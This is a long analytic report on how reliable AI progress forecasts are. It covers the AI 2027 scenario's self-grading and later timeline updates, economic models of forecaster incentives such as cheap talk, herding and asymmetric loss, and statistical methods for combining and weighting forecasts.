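The choice of statements affects a list's results as much as the deadlines do. The Ledger collects "the loudest public predictions", and by September 2026 only one of its five settled forecasts had come true. That was a bet that AI would win olympiad gold by 2025, made by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk who does not run an AI company. In jessicata's list, eight of the 11 graded predictions about 2025 overestimated progress. She warns that people who expect striking progress are more likely to make striking short-term predictions.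 Both lists therefore probably make the industry look worse than a complete record would.

Todd's period has the opposite effect because AI progress was unusually fast in those 18 months. The more optimistic groups he compares were generally more accurate, but any group that always expects rapid progress will look accurate in such a period, even without special knowledge, and will do badly in a slower one. In 2016, for example, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The number of US radiologists grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023. One of Todd's own forecasts also appears too optimistic. He expected leading AI companies' revenue to reach $225 billion a year by the end of 2026, while OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion in July.

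### AI 2027: the most likely year and the median

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over programming at a leading company, then takes over AI research itself, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027.

*AI 2027* describes faster progress than its authors' median forecasts, though many readers took the title as their central forecast. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author explained that Kokotajlo's median for the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. They kept the story in 2027 because it was still his most likely single year and because changing it would have been annoying. The other authors' medians were later, some in the early 2030s. The co-author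 suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile scenario, meaning there is about a one-in-five chance of faster progress.

The most likely year and the median differ when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. Suppose someone gives an event a 10% chance of coming in 2026, 25% in 2027, 17% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 36% later. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance that the event comes by the end of that year is only 35%. The cumulative chance passes 50% in 2028, which is therefore the median year.

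A scenario that always continues with the most likely next event tends to be even faster. If ten steps in a row each have an 80% chance of taking one month and a 20% chance of taking six, such a scenario gives every step one month and lasts ten months. But the chance that all ten steps take one month is only 11%, and the most likely total is 20 months.

### How the authors scored themselves

Lifland and Kokotajlo have graded their AI 2027 scenario more openly than most company leaders grade their own claims. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the scenario's numbers with what happened. The last row of the table comes from Todd.

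| Measure | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue, end of 2025 | $18bn | About $20bn |
| Leading company worth $500bn | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Largest AI company's yearly revenue, September 2026 | $38bn | About $65bn |

In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's. Taking each prediction separately would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they thought the lower number was a better guide. The score for METR's time horizons ranges from 66% to 104%, depending on whether one uses the curve they originally published, which contained an error, or the one their model should have produced.

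By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had raised the estimate to 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, a development that the scenario places 20 months after publication would take 22 to 29 months, a delay factor of 1.1 to 1.4. Some of the improvement may come from dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the software score that had lagged badly. The scenario also made mistakes about events outside the laboratory. They call the public's attention to AI their biggest predictive error, and China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort as the scenario expected.

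The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (2026) reports that three of the group's staff who published their results from the AI Digest survey for 2025 came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. They did worst on questions where they expected too much progress in software or machine-learning research.

### The latest dates

The group's main milestone is the "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to code. In August 2026 its three forecasters gave these dates, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development:

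| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Their simplest method starts from how much AI already speeds up coding at AI companies. If U is that speed-up (2 means twice as fast), they assume that U − 1 doubles at a steady rate:

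months remaining = doubling time × log₂[(U at the milestone − 1) / (U now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median guesses were a speed-up of 2 at present, a speed-up of 20 at the milestone, and five months for each doubling of the speed-up minus 1. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. Starting instead from 4, which Anthropic's employees estimated as their own speed-up in April, would move the date to about September 2027. Starting from 1.04, the low end of a METR study, would move it to about spring 2030.

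Their dates have moved quickly. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was late 2029. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved it to mid-2028. The largest change came on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, where Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than only the best human ones. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Lifland's date for a more demanding milestone is now over two years earlier than his August date for an easier one.

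The main reasons were METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and its guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters conclude that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Less than three months before, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% in even their fastest forecast.

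A result that surprising is a reason to doubt both the measurement and the model. An acceleration of only 1.3 would not have surprised METR, and applying the 80% to it on a logarithmic scale puts AI's contribution at about 1.2. The forecasters support their new dates with several simple extrapolations, most of which end between July 2027 and mid-2028. But these are not independent of one another, because some use staff-reported speed-ups or Anthropic's published automation figures. Outsiders also cannot see most of METR's strongest evidence.

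### The critics

One criticism is that the scenario scores well on the wrong measures. A writer at Second Thoughts pointed out that, in the authors' first scoring, AI had sped up research by only 17% as much as they had predicted. The 65% came mainly from measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The authors replied that revenue, which reflects what customers find useful, had since moved ahead of the scenario. If METR is right about Anthropic, the speed-up of research is now ahead of the scenario too, and this criticism is much weaker.

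Naam's criticism is harder to answer. He compares the original scenario's task lengths with the same real-work data he used to question METR's chart, and finds them 111 times too high for OpenAI and 114 times too high for Google. He adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario implied. The error in the scenario's original curve may explain some of the gap, but it can hardly explain a factor of 100.

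Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a very different estimate, with the time horizon on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies only two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks and no rapid growth in the gap. It puts the horizon around 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check. These estimates make it likely that AI's lead in checkable work is real and that its ability in ordinary work is much more uncertain. The 2027 dates depend heavily on whether AI research is closer to checkable work or ordinary work, which these estimates don't settle.

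### Using these forecasts

Leaders' statements are most useful as early signs of which ability is likely to come next. Schmidt named the right field in his remark about mathematicians, when most AI researchers thought such results were decades away. Such statements are more useful when they include a measurable quantity. In 2025 Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that models would work alone for eight hours by mid-2026. METR measured a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026.

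Such claims are unlikely to come true by their stated deadlines, since none of the five in the table clearly did. Adding one success and one failure to the record, a standard rule for small samples, gives (0 + 1) / (5 + 2), or about 14%. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because the table contains famous claims rather than typical ones. For capabilities, a reasonable main range is one to three times the stated period, with some probability left for much later dates. Amodei gave a similar margin in a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, when he judged that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". That margin is small for a forecast about 2030 but several times longer than the three to six months he gave for code.

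The same delay factor should not be applied to forecasts of jobs or output, because the record gives no upper limit on those delays. AI companies' revenue is an exception, since even bullish forecasters have underestimated it. One forecaster who graded their own 2025 predictions on the blog Planned Obsolescence had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and "much too bearish" about revenue. Suppose a company leader says in December 2026 that AI will replace most accountants within a year. The useful part is the implied claim that AI will be able to do most accounting tasks, which might come true between the end of 2027 and the end of 2029. The official occupational projection is still the better starting point for estimating how many accountants will be employed, with extra room for lower numbers.

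## How incentives affect what assessments say

Like company leaders, officials and evaluators can have interests besides accuracy. An official may want to avoid blame, and an evaluator may need a company's permission to test its next model. Economists have modelled how such interests would change a rational forecaster's predictions. They can lead forecasters to exaggerate, to be vaguer, or to move their forecasts closer to what everyone else expects.

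### Cheap talk

Economists call communication "cheap talk" when the speaker faces no extra penalty for saying something false. Crawford and Sobel (1982) found in *Strategic Information Transmission* that when a better-informed speaker's wishes differ from the listener's, the speaker can in effect convey only the range in which the truth lies, not the exact figure.

A standard example in Dean's *Cheap Talk* (2017) can be adapted to an AI company. Suppose the company knows what share of office tasks its new model can do, while investors consider every figure from 0% to 100% equally likely. The company wants investors to believe the share is ten points higher than it is. If they trusted any exact figure it reported, the company would add ten points to the true one, and if they subtracted ten to compensate, it would add 20.

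The company can still credibly tell investors whether the share is above or below 30%. Investors will estimate the middle of the range they hear, which is 15% for "below" and 65% for "above". If the true share is 25%, the company wants investors to believe 35%. The 15% estimate is 20 points from that and the 65% estimate is 30 points from it, so the company does best by telling the truth. Telling the truth is also best for every other true value.

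If the company wants to add a fraction b of the whole scale, it can convey at most n ranges, where n is the largest whole number for which:

2b × n(n − 1) < 1

A company that wants investors' estimate to be one point above the true value can credibly tell them which of seven ranges the value falls in. If it wants to add ten points, it can convey only two ranges. At 25 points or more, a single range covers every possible value, so investors learn nothing.

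The ranges also differ in width: in the example, "above 30%" covers 70 points and "below 30%" covers only 30, so investors learn more when the company admits to a weak result than when it claims a strong one. OpenAI made this kind of admission when it reported that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones. A forecaster learns more from that report than they would from general praise for the same models.

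Sarma and colleagues rate capital investment as one of the more robust signals about AI, because investors lose money if they are wrong. Building a data centre is therefore better evidence of a company's beliefs than giving an interview, although those beliefs may still be wrong.

### Reputational herding

In Scharfstein and Stein's *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), managers who worry about their reputations copy other managers' investments and ignore their own evidence. The key assumption, as Moreno de Barreda explains in *Reputational Herding* (2011), is that able managers all see part of the same truth, while the others see unrelated noise. When able managers are unlucky, they are therefore wrong together, so a manager who makes the same mistake as everyone else can still seem able.

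Suppose two forecasters predict whether AI will pass a certain test this year. Each has a 50% chance of being able. Able forecasters see the same evidence, which points to the right answer 80% of the time, and the others are in effect tossing separate coins. If the audience takes both forecasts at face value, it should judge the second forecaster's chance of being able as follows:

| Second forecaster | Turns out right | Turns out wrong |
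|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the first | 65% | 46% |
| Disagreed with the first | 53% | 13% |

A forecaster who disagrees with an earlier forecast badly damages their reputation if they are wrong, and if they are right, they gain less than if both forecasts had been right. A second forecaster whose evidence contradicts the first forecast therefore has a reason to hide that evidence, and if they do, readers see two forecasts based on only one person's evidence.

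Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, showed that herding can occur in this model even if able people do not share the same evidence, so the problem may be wider than the original paper suggested. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* predicts that people with high reputations will herd less, because they trust their own evidence more and a mistake hurts them less, and that experts with highly correlated information will herd more. Many AI forecasters rely on the same few benchmarks and METR chart, so their field may be especially prone to herding. Yoshua Bengio's note about o3, which went further than the report he chaired, fits the prediction about reputation, but it is only one case.

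### Standing out

Forecasters who want attention have a reason to move away from the consensus. In Laster, Bennett and Geoum's *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1999), some customers follow forecasters' performance closely, while occasional customers go to whoever did best last time.

Suppose 100 forecasters all agree that slow AI progress has a 50% chance, moderate progress 30% and rapid progress 20%. Those who name the right outcome share $100,000. If everyone predicts slow progress, each can expect $500 on average, but one person who switches to rapid progress can expect $20,000. Others will follow until 50 predict slow progress, 30 moderate and 20 rapid. Each forecaster can then expect $1,000, and nobody gains by switching.

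All 100 people believe the same thing, but their forecasts now look like a deep disagreement. A reader could still get the right probabilities by counting the forecasts, but not by listening only to the boldest 20. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (2015) adds that exaggeration makes a forecaster less likely to win but more visible if they do. In AI forecasting, correctly predicting superintelligence in 2027 would make someone far more famous than correctly predicting another year of steady progress.

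Some evidence suggests that forecasters behave this way. Laster, Bennett and Geoum reported in a 1997 working paper that the consensus beat almost every individual forecaster, yet many forecasters regularly departed from it by a wide margin. Forecasters who cared only about accuracy could have copied the consensus.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, compare the pull towards the consensus with the push away from it. Suppose the public expects AI to score 40% on a benchmark, while a forecaster's private evidence points to 80% and is exactly as reliable as the public expectation. The forecaster's best answer depends on the goal:

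| Goal | Weight on private evidence | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Be accurate | 0.50 | 60% |
| Look well informed | 0.25 | 50% |
| Win a contest | 0.62 | 65% |

Suppose the public estimate is 40% and a forecaster's private evidence points to 80%. An accurate forecaster averages the two and reports 60%. A forecaster who wants to look well informed reports 50% instead, so that the audience will think the private evidence was close to the truth. The best guess of the truth is 60%, and an honest forecaster whose evidence pointed to 60% would report 50%. This works only while the audience expects honesty. Once the audience stops expecting it, forecasters can convey only coarse information, as in cheap talk.

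In a winner-take-all contest with very many players, most forecasters stay fairly close to the public expectation. A forecaster who moves a little away from 60% is hardly less likely to be right, but would share the prize with fewer people. If everyone reasons this way, the equilibrium weight w on private evidence satisfies w² + w = 1, so w is about 0.62.

Stock analysts' earnings forecasts are more consistent with forecasters trying to win a contest than with forecasters trying to look well informed. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite studies in which analysts moved too far from the consensus, but other economists have questioned the statistical strength of such findings.

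### Unequal costs of error

A forecaster with nobody to impress may still have a reason to report something other than the middle of the range. If one kind of mistake has worse consequences than the other, a rational forecaster will lean towards the less serious one. Ottaviani and Sørensen trace this point to the economists Clive Granger (1969) and Arnold Zellner (1986).

Suppose a grid operator thinks that data centres in its region will need between 600 and 1,000 megawatts in 2030, with every value equally likely. Each megawatt of shortage costs three times as much as each megawatt of unused capacity. Raising the forecast by one megawatt saves three units of cost if demand turns out higher and wastes one if it turns out lower. The operator should therefore keep raising the forecast until:

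3 × chance that demand is higher = 1 × chance that demand is lower

If a megawatt of shortage costs three times as much as a megawatt of unused capacity, the best forecast is the one that demand has a 75% chance of falling below. That is the 75th percentile, 900 megawatts, rather than the median of 800. If the costs were reversed, the best forecast would be the 25th percentile, 700 megawatts. When forecasting a date, an agency that considers being caught unprepared three times as bad as preparing too soon should report the 25th percentile, an early year.

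A report of 900 megawatts is an honest answer to the operator's own problem, but it misleads a reader who takes it for the median. *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2005) shows that the usual statistical tests can hardly tell an irrational forecaster from a rational one for whom errors in one direction are worse than errors in the other. Repeated errors in one direction are therefore not enough to show incompetence. Readers can avoid the problem by asking for several percentiles and choosing the one that reflects how harmful each kind of error would be to them.

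### Official optimism and scientific caution

Government budget forecasts provide some of the best evidence that such pressures affect official work. Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, compared the official forecasts of 33 countries with what happened. On average, governments expected better budgets and faster growth than they got:

| Forecast made | Budget balance too high by | Yearly growth too high by |
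|---|---|---|
| One year ahead | 0.2% of GDP | 0.4 points |
| Two years ahead | 0.8% of GDP | 1.1 points |
| Three years ahead | 1.5% of GDP | 1.8 points |

A government that forecasts strong growth has no need to cut spending or raise taxes now. Official forecasts are more overoptimistic at longer horizons, which Frankel attributes to greater uncertainty leaving more room for wishful thinking. The three-year budget forecasts of the United States and the United Kingdom were too optimistic by around 3% of GDP, about the size of their average deficits, so in effect both governments kept forecasting that their deficits would disappear.

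The euro area's legal limit on deficits, 3% of GDP, seems to have made governments' budget forecasts worse. For every 1% that output stood above its trend, forecasts two years ahead were too optimistic by a further 0.26% of GDP across all the countries studied, and by about 0.5% in those subject to the limit. According to *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, most euro countries that exceeded the limit kept forecasting deficits below 3% every year until the crisis of 2010.

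The averages probably overstate the effect of politics, because many of the records are short and end in 2009, during a recession that surprised private forecasters too. But the recession does not explain why governments kept forecasting deficits just within the legal limit.

Frankel recommends Chile's solution, which is to have two panels of experts, rather than officials, estimate the economy's long-run trend and the medium-term price of copper. Chile's one-year forecasts were too pessimistic on average, by 0.8 points for growth and 1.4% of GDP for the budget. Those averages cover 1977 to 2009, but the system dates only from 2000, so we can't tell from them how much of the pessimism came from the panels. Politicians can also manipulate an independent forecaster. American legislators have given tax cuts false expiry dates so that the Congressional Budget Office had to project a smaller loss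 of revenue.

Scientific assessments may be too cautious. In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?*, Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues (2013) reviewed studies of past climate projections and argued that the UN climate panel's reports had tended to underestimate important changes. They attribute this largely to the norms of science. Researchers value restraint and scepticism, so they may demand stronger evidence for an alarming estimate than for a mild one. Raising a false alarm also harms a scientist more than failing to raise a justified one. The paper discusses selected cases and does not score every projection, so it is evidence of a tendency but does not support adjusting assessments by a fixed amount.

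The International AI Safety Report was too cautious when it stated that AI could not solve problems requiring new insight. But Stanford's first AI100 panel, also made up of experts, was too optimistic about driverless cars.

### What each kind of source stands to gain or lose

Surveyed AI researchers gain nothing from an accurate answer, so the main risk is carelessness rather than a bias in one direction. Question wording has a large effect on the dates they give, which is consistent with carelessness. Anonymity alone would not remove other motives. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite evidence that economists face much the same incentives in an anonymous survey as in a public one. But most AI researchers, unlike those economists, do not make a living from their forecasts.

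Tournament players have a better reason to be accurate if the organisers reward the score itself. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely and reports a probability r can expect a Brier score of 0.7(1 − r)² + 0.3r². This is lowest, and therefore best, when r is 70%. If only the top few players win money or fame, a bold forecast may give a player a better chance of winning than an honest one. A question about 2040 may not be scored for years, so neither reward matters much yet, and a player may care more about how the answer looks to other forecasters.

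Officials can be blamed for raising a false alarm or for missing a real danger. They may face the blame for a false alarm alone, but if they miss a danger, they can usually point to other experts who missed it too. This encourages caution and agreement until a shock makes missing a danger the worse mistake. Officials who want a budget have a reason to be less cautious. The planners of Japan's Fifth Generation project, who were seeking funding, were too optimistic, while ALPAC and Lighthill, who were reviewing past spending, were too pessimistic. AI could also give finance ministries a new reason for the optimism that Frankel found, since a forecast of an AI boom would make today's deficits look temporary.

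AI companies speak to investors, recruits and regulators at once. Forecasts that advanced AI will arrive soon attract money and staff, but their effect on regulators is harder to predict, because claims that AI will be very powerful may bring stricter rules as well as giving companies influence over those rules. Companies also have a motive to exaggerate what AI can do today. Sarma and colleagues warn that much of the evidence on how far AI speeds up AI research comes from company staff with a reason to emphasise its contribution. The companies keep the best data, such as internal productivity figures, to themselves.

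Companies can also help make their own forecasts come true, which the basic models of herding and exaggeration rule out. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which originally described steady growth in the number of components on a chip. Chip makers adopted this observation as a shared plan because any company that fell behind would lose to competitors. A bold AI forecast can likewise attract the money and researchers needed to fulfil it. An AI company can do this more easily for a forecast about a new capability than for one about its use in other businesses, which the company does not control.

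Evaluators depend on companies for access and sometimes for funding. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced o3's results. OpenAI's access gave outsiders less reason to trust the score, though it does not prove that OpenAI trained its models on the answers. Meta submitted a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick to LM Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, and released a substantially different version. Sarma and colleagues also cite research showing that outside testers often get much lower scores than developers report.

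The direction of an evaluator's bias depends on the test. A company wants high scores in mathematics but may prefer low ones on a test of whether its model helps people make weapons. An evaluator worried about losing access to the company's models might therefore overstate their useful abilities and understate their dangerous ones.

Safety organisations often depend on donors who are worried about AI, so forecasting early dates and high risks can bring them support. But they also want to be believed next time, which weakens this incentive, especially if they publish forecasts that people can soon check. People also move between safety organisations, AI companies and forecasting groups. Sarma and colleagues warn that shared social networks and incentives can lead these groups to make the same errors, even when no money passes between them.

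Their report for RAND recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and RAND's own position shows how hard that is. Philanthropic gifts helped pay for the report, though RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings. AI models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the first draft, which human researchers directed, checked and revised. The report also urges governments to fund more independent testing and lists RAND among the organisations that do it. That recommendation may well be right, but it would benefit RAND, and readers can judge this only because RAND disclosed the details.

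### Motive and record

A motive can suggest the direction of an error, but it does not prove that there is one, and sometimes the same motive can lead to errors in either direction. According to Ottaviani and Sørensen, people who care about their reputation should stay close to the consensus if they know no more about their own ability than the audience does, but have a reason to exaggerate if they know they are good. Budget targets can also bias forecasts in either direction. Canada overestimated its deficits from 1994 to 2004, which Frankel suggests may have been a way to avoid missing its balanced-budget target, while euro governments under a deficit limit were too optimistic.

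In several of the scored cases, a source's incentives were a poor guide to its forecast or its accuracy. Researchers had no obvious reason to give late dates, yet their 2023 forecast for a Millennium-type problem was about 24 years too late. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were rewarded for accuracy and still greatly underestimated progress on benchmarks. OpenAI had a strong incentive to promise great discoveries, but expected only very small ones from AI in 2026. Eric Schmidt's forecast about AI mathematicians was one of the best of 2025, although his ties to the industry could have seemed a reason to dismiss it.

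The pattern of a source's errors is better evidence of bias than its motives are. Euro governments' forecasts are suspicious because their errors repeatedly put them on the convenient side of a legal limit, and there is no reason to expect that pattern from honest mistakes. A similar test for an AI company would be to compare the dates it gives investors and regulators for the same milestone in the same month. If the dates differ, the company is not giving at least one audience its best estimate.

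## How to combine sources and set their weights

A forecaster who has several sources, and some idea of how each tends to be wrong, can turn them into one estimate in five steps:

1. Restate each source's answer as an answer to the same question.
2. Bring each answer up to date.
3. Correct it for the source's usual bias.
4. Weight the sources and combine them.
5. Widen the range around the result.

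Someone who measures a source's bias before updating its figures will count the error from outdated figures as bias, and may then correct for it twice. For example, an outdated starting figure caused nearly half of the AI Digest group's error on revenue.

### The same question, the same date

Some forecasts can be restated with simple arithmetic, such as multiplying a conditional chance of AGI by the chance that the condition holds. Others are hard to restate. Sarma and colleagues point out that Metaculus needs a definition of AGI narrow enough for its questions to be resolved, which probably makes its dates earlier than those in surveys with broader definitions. Nobody knows how many years earlier, so an average of the two kinds of date isn't a forecast of AGI under either definition.

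Changing how a source's measure is converted into a milestone can also shift a forecast, even when the measure stays the same. The AI Futures Project used METR's time horizons to date its "automated coder", so its forecasters had to decide how long a horizon such a system would need. Kokotajlo and colleagues report that in early 2026 he lowered this requirement from three years to one, at 80% success, after seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do. The difference is 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the doubling time he was then using. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the group acknowledged that the milestone may not correspond to any finite horizon.

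METR (2026) describes a similar problem in converting a time horizon into a speed-up of research. The conversion would require measuring how long people spend prompting an AI system, waiting for it and checking its work, which takes data such as screen recordings. If a conversion needs data that nobody has, it is better to leave the source out of the average and use it only as a check.

Updating is easier when the source gives both a forecast and the starting value behind it:

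updated forecast = old forecast × (current value / starting value the source used)

This adjustment keeps the source's projected growth and replaces only the starting point. If some of that growth has already happened, the forecaster should also shorten the period over which the rest applies. There is no equally simple rule for a date such as 2047, because survey respondents do not say what level of AI they started from.

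### How far to correct for bias

Suppose a source's past forecasts were too low by one doubling on average. Adding a full doubling to its next forecast would treat the past average as the source's true bias, although part of it was luck. A standard remedy is to shrink the correction:

correction = average past error × n / (n + k)

Here n is the number of independent past errors, and k is the number at which the forecaster would apply half of the average error. In the usual statistical model, k is the variance of a source's individual errors around its own bias, divided by the variance of true biases across sources. If the standard deviation is about one doubling for individual errors and about 0.7 of a doubling for biases, k is 1 / 0.49, or about 2. The forecaster then applies a third of the average error after one observation, half after two and five-sixths after ten.

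The hard part is counting n. When errors have a correlation of ρ with one another, m of them are worth only this many independent ones:

n = m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If errors have a correlation of 0.7 with each other, four of them count as 1.3 independent errors and forty count as 1.4. The count never exceeds 1 / 0.7, or 1.43, however many are added.

Benchmark forecasts from a single period come close to this case. In the 2022 tournament, one unexpected improvement in a few language models made all three benchmark forecasts wrong. A forecaster learns much more from misses that are several years apart, or that concern different things, such as robots and revenue.

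The estimate of a bias can also change quickly. By July 2026, with more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised their February estimate of progress from 65% to about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*. Someone who had slowed the scenario down by 35% in February would have corrected too much. Some sources, including *AI 2027*, need a correction towards slower progress.

### The revision test

Most long-range AI forecasts have no outcome yet, so nobody can calculate their average error, but readers can still check how forecasters revise them. In *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987), the economist William Nordhaus considered repeated forecasts of a single event. If each forecast already uses everything known at the time, only news can change it, and nobody can predict the direction of news. One revision therefore shouldn't help predict the next. If revisions keep going in the same direction, the forecaster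 is probably responding to new evidence too slowly.

Suppose the evidence supports a forecast of 2030, but a forecaster starts from 2050 and moves only halfway towards 2030 at each update. The forecasts will be 2040, 2035 and then 2032 or 2033. Anyone who notices the pattern can forecast about 2030 immediately.

Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko (2015) turned this idea into a measurement by comparing each revision with the error that remained after it:

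outcome − new forecast = β × (new forecast − old forecast) + chance error

If β is zero, the revision went far enough on average. In the example, β is 1, because the remaining gap always equals the last step. For professional forecasts of US inflation, Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimated a β of about 1.2, so on average the forecasters had moved less than halfway. This can happen even when each person rightly discounts their own noisy evidence, because averaging removes much of the noise but keeps the discount, so the average forecast moves too little.

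AI timelines show the pattern that Nordhaus warned about. The survey date for HLMI moved from 2061 to 2047 over three rounds. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median date on Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, which compared AI's computing power with estimates of the brain's, gave a median of around 2050. Analyses that put newer trends into such models now give about 2030. In April, August and November 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier.

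Estimates of the doubling time for METR's time horizon have also kept falling. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. METR's latest estimate is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. A forecaster who kept using the long-run average would have had to revise in the same direction each time.

In one case, we can compare a revision with what followed. In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. If 3.6 months is right, both revised in the right direction but not far enough. On a logarithmic scale, Kokotajlo's remaining error was a third as large as his revision, and Lifland's was slightly larger than his revision. But this is closer to one observation than two, because both used the same data and METR measured the new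 rate on a different set of tasks.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, likewise writes that many of the changes in November's wider shift to earlier dates "feel like people fixing their failure to update previously", since OpenAI and Anthropic had already described how fast they were moving. He also worries that some people are now overreacting, and unlike the AI Futures Project, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%.

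The evidence for slow updating is weaker than it looks from the number of revisions. Three revisions have a one-in-four chance of all going the same way by luck. The various groups also reacted to the same events, so their revisions are not independent evidence. And even a forecaster who updates correctly, after giving an event a 10% chance, has up to a 20% chance of later raising it to 50% or more.

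Some forecasters have also lowered their expectations for AI. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that models might manage eight-hour tasks by August 2025, and when they did not, he had a reason to expect slower progress. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, among experts on the panel who answered twice, 15% raised their estimate of AI's importance by more than one point on the ten-point scale and 11% lowered it by more than one point.

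The test therefore supports moving a forecast slightly further in the direction of its last revision. Applying the inflation forecasters' β of 1.2 to the survey's 13-year shift would move HLMI from 2047 to about 2031. That is far too large a change to infer from one shift between two different samples of researchers, especially when changing the form of the question changes the answer by 17 years.

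### Weights from past errors

Once the forecaster has corrected for bias, what remains is noise. In *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969), J. M. Bates and Clive Granger derived the weights that make the combined error of two unbiased sources as small as possible. If σ₁ and σ₂ are the typical sizes of their errors and ρ is the correlation between those errors, source 1 should get:

w₁ = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

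Source 2 gets the remaining weight. If the errors are independent, each weight is proportional to 1/σ². The table uses σ₁ = 1 and σ₂ = 0.6, so source 1 is noisier.

| Correlation | Weight on noisier source | Typical error with these weights | Typical error of a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 8% | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.72 |

The better source has a typical error of 0.6. Adding an independent second source reduces this to 0.51, even though the second source is much worse. When the two sources' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the improvement is less than 1%. At a correlation of 0.6, the second source doesn't help, and averaging it in makes the result worse.

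When the correlation is above 0.6, the noisier source's weight becomes negative. At a correlation of 0.8 the weight is −30%, which moves the combined estimate away from the noisier source. This makes sense if the correlation is known exactly, because the noisier source is then mostly useful for estimating the error that both sources share. No forecaster of AI knows the correlation that well, so zero is a sensible minimum for the weight.

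### Performance weights and plain averages

Bates and Granger's formula needs reliable values for σ₁, σ₂ and ρ, but a forecaster may have only a handful of scored forecasts from which to estimate them. Suppose two sources are equally good and independent, and each has five scored forecasts. One time in ten, luck alone will make one source's error variance look at least five times the other's. At a ratio of five, the formula would give the unlucky source about 17% of the weight and the lucky one 83%, and the combined forecast's error variance would be about 45% higher than with a plain average.

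Plain averaging also loses accuracy. In the table's example with independent errors, it makes the variance 28% higher than the best weights would. But to do better, the forecaster has to know which source is more accurate, and by roughly how much. In 1989 Robert Clemen reviewed some 200 studies of combined forecasts and concluded that simple averages often do as well as more elaborate methods. A compromise is to move part of the way from equal weights to the estimated ones. Going halfway in the independent case would give the noisier source 38% of the weight instead of 26%.

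Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked on risk analysis at Delft, developed a way to weight experts by their performance on test questions before the forecast question resolves. The analyst asks each expert for a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile on usually ten or more questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know but the expert does not. If an expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true values should fall below the lowest figure, 45% in each of the two middle ranges and 5% above the highest. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The analyst weights each expert by this score multiplied by another that rewards narrow ranges, and gives no weight to experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off.

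These weights can be extremely unequal. Suppose two experts give equally narrow ranges on ten questions. For the first expert, five true values fall between the 5th percentile and the median, and five between the median and the 95th percentile, which gives a calibration score of 0.55. The second expert repeatedly underestimates progress, so only two true values fall in the lower range and three in the upper, while five lie above the 95th percentile. The second expert scores 0.0006 and would get about 1/900 of the first expert's weight.

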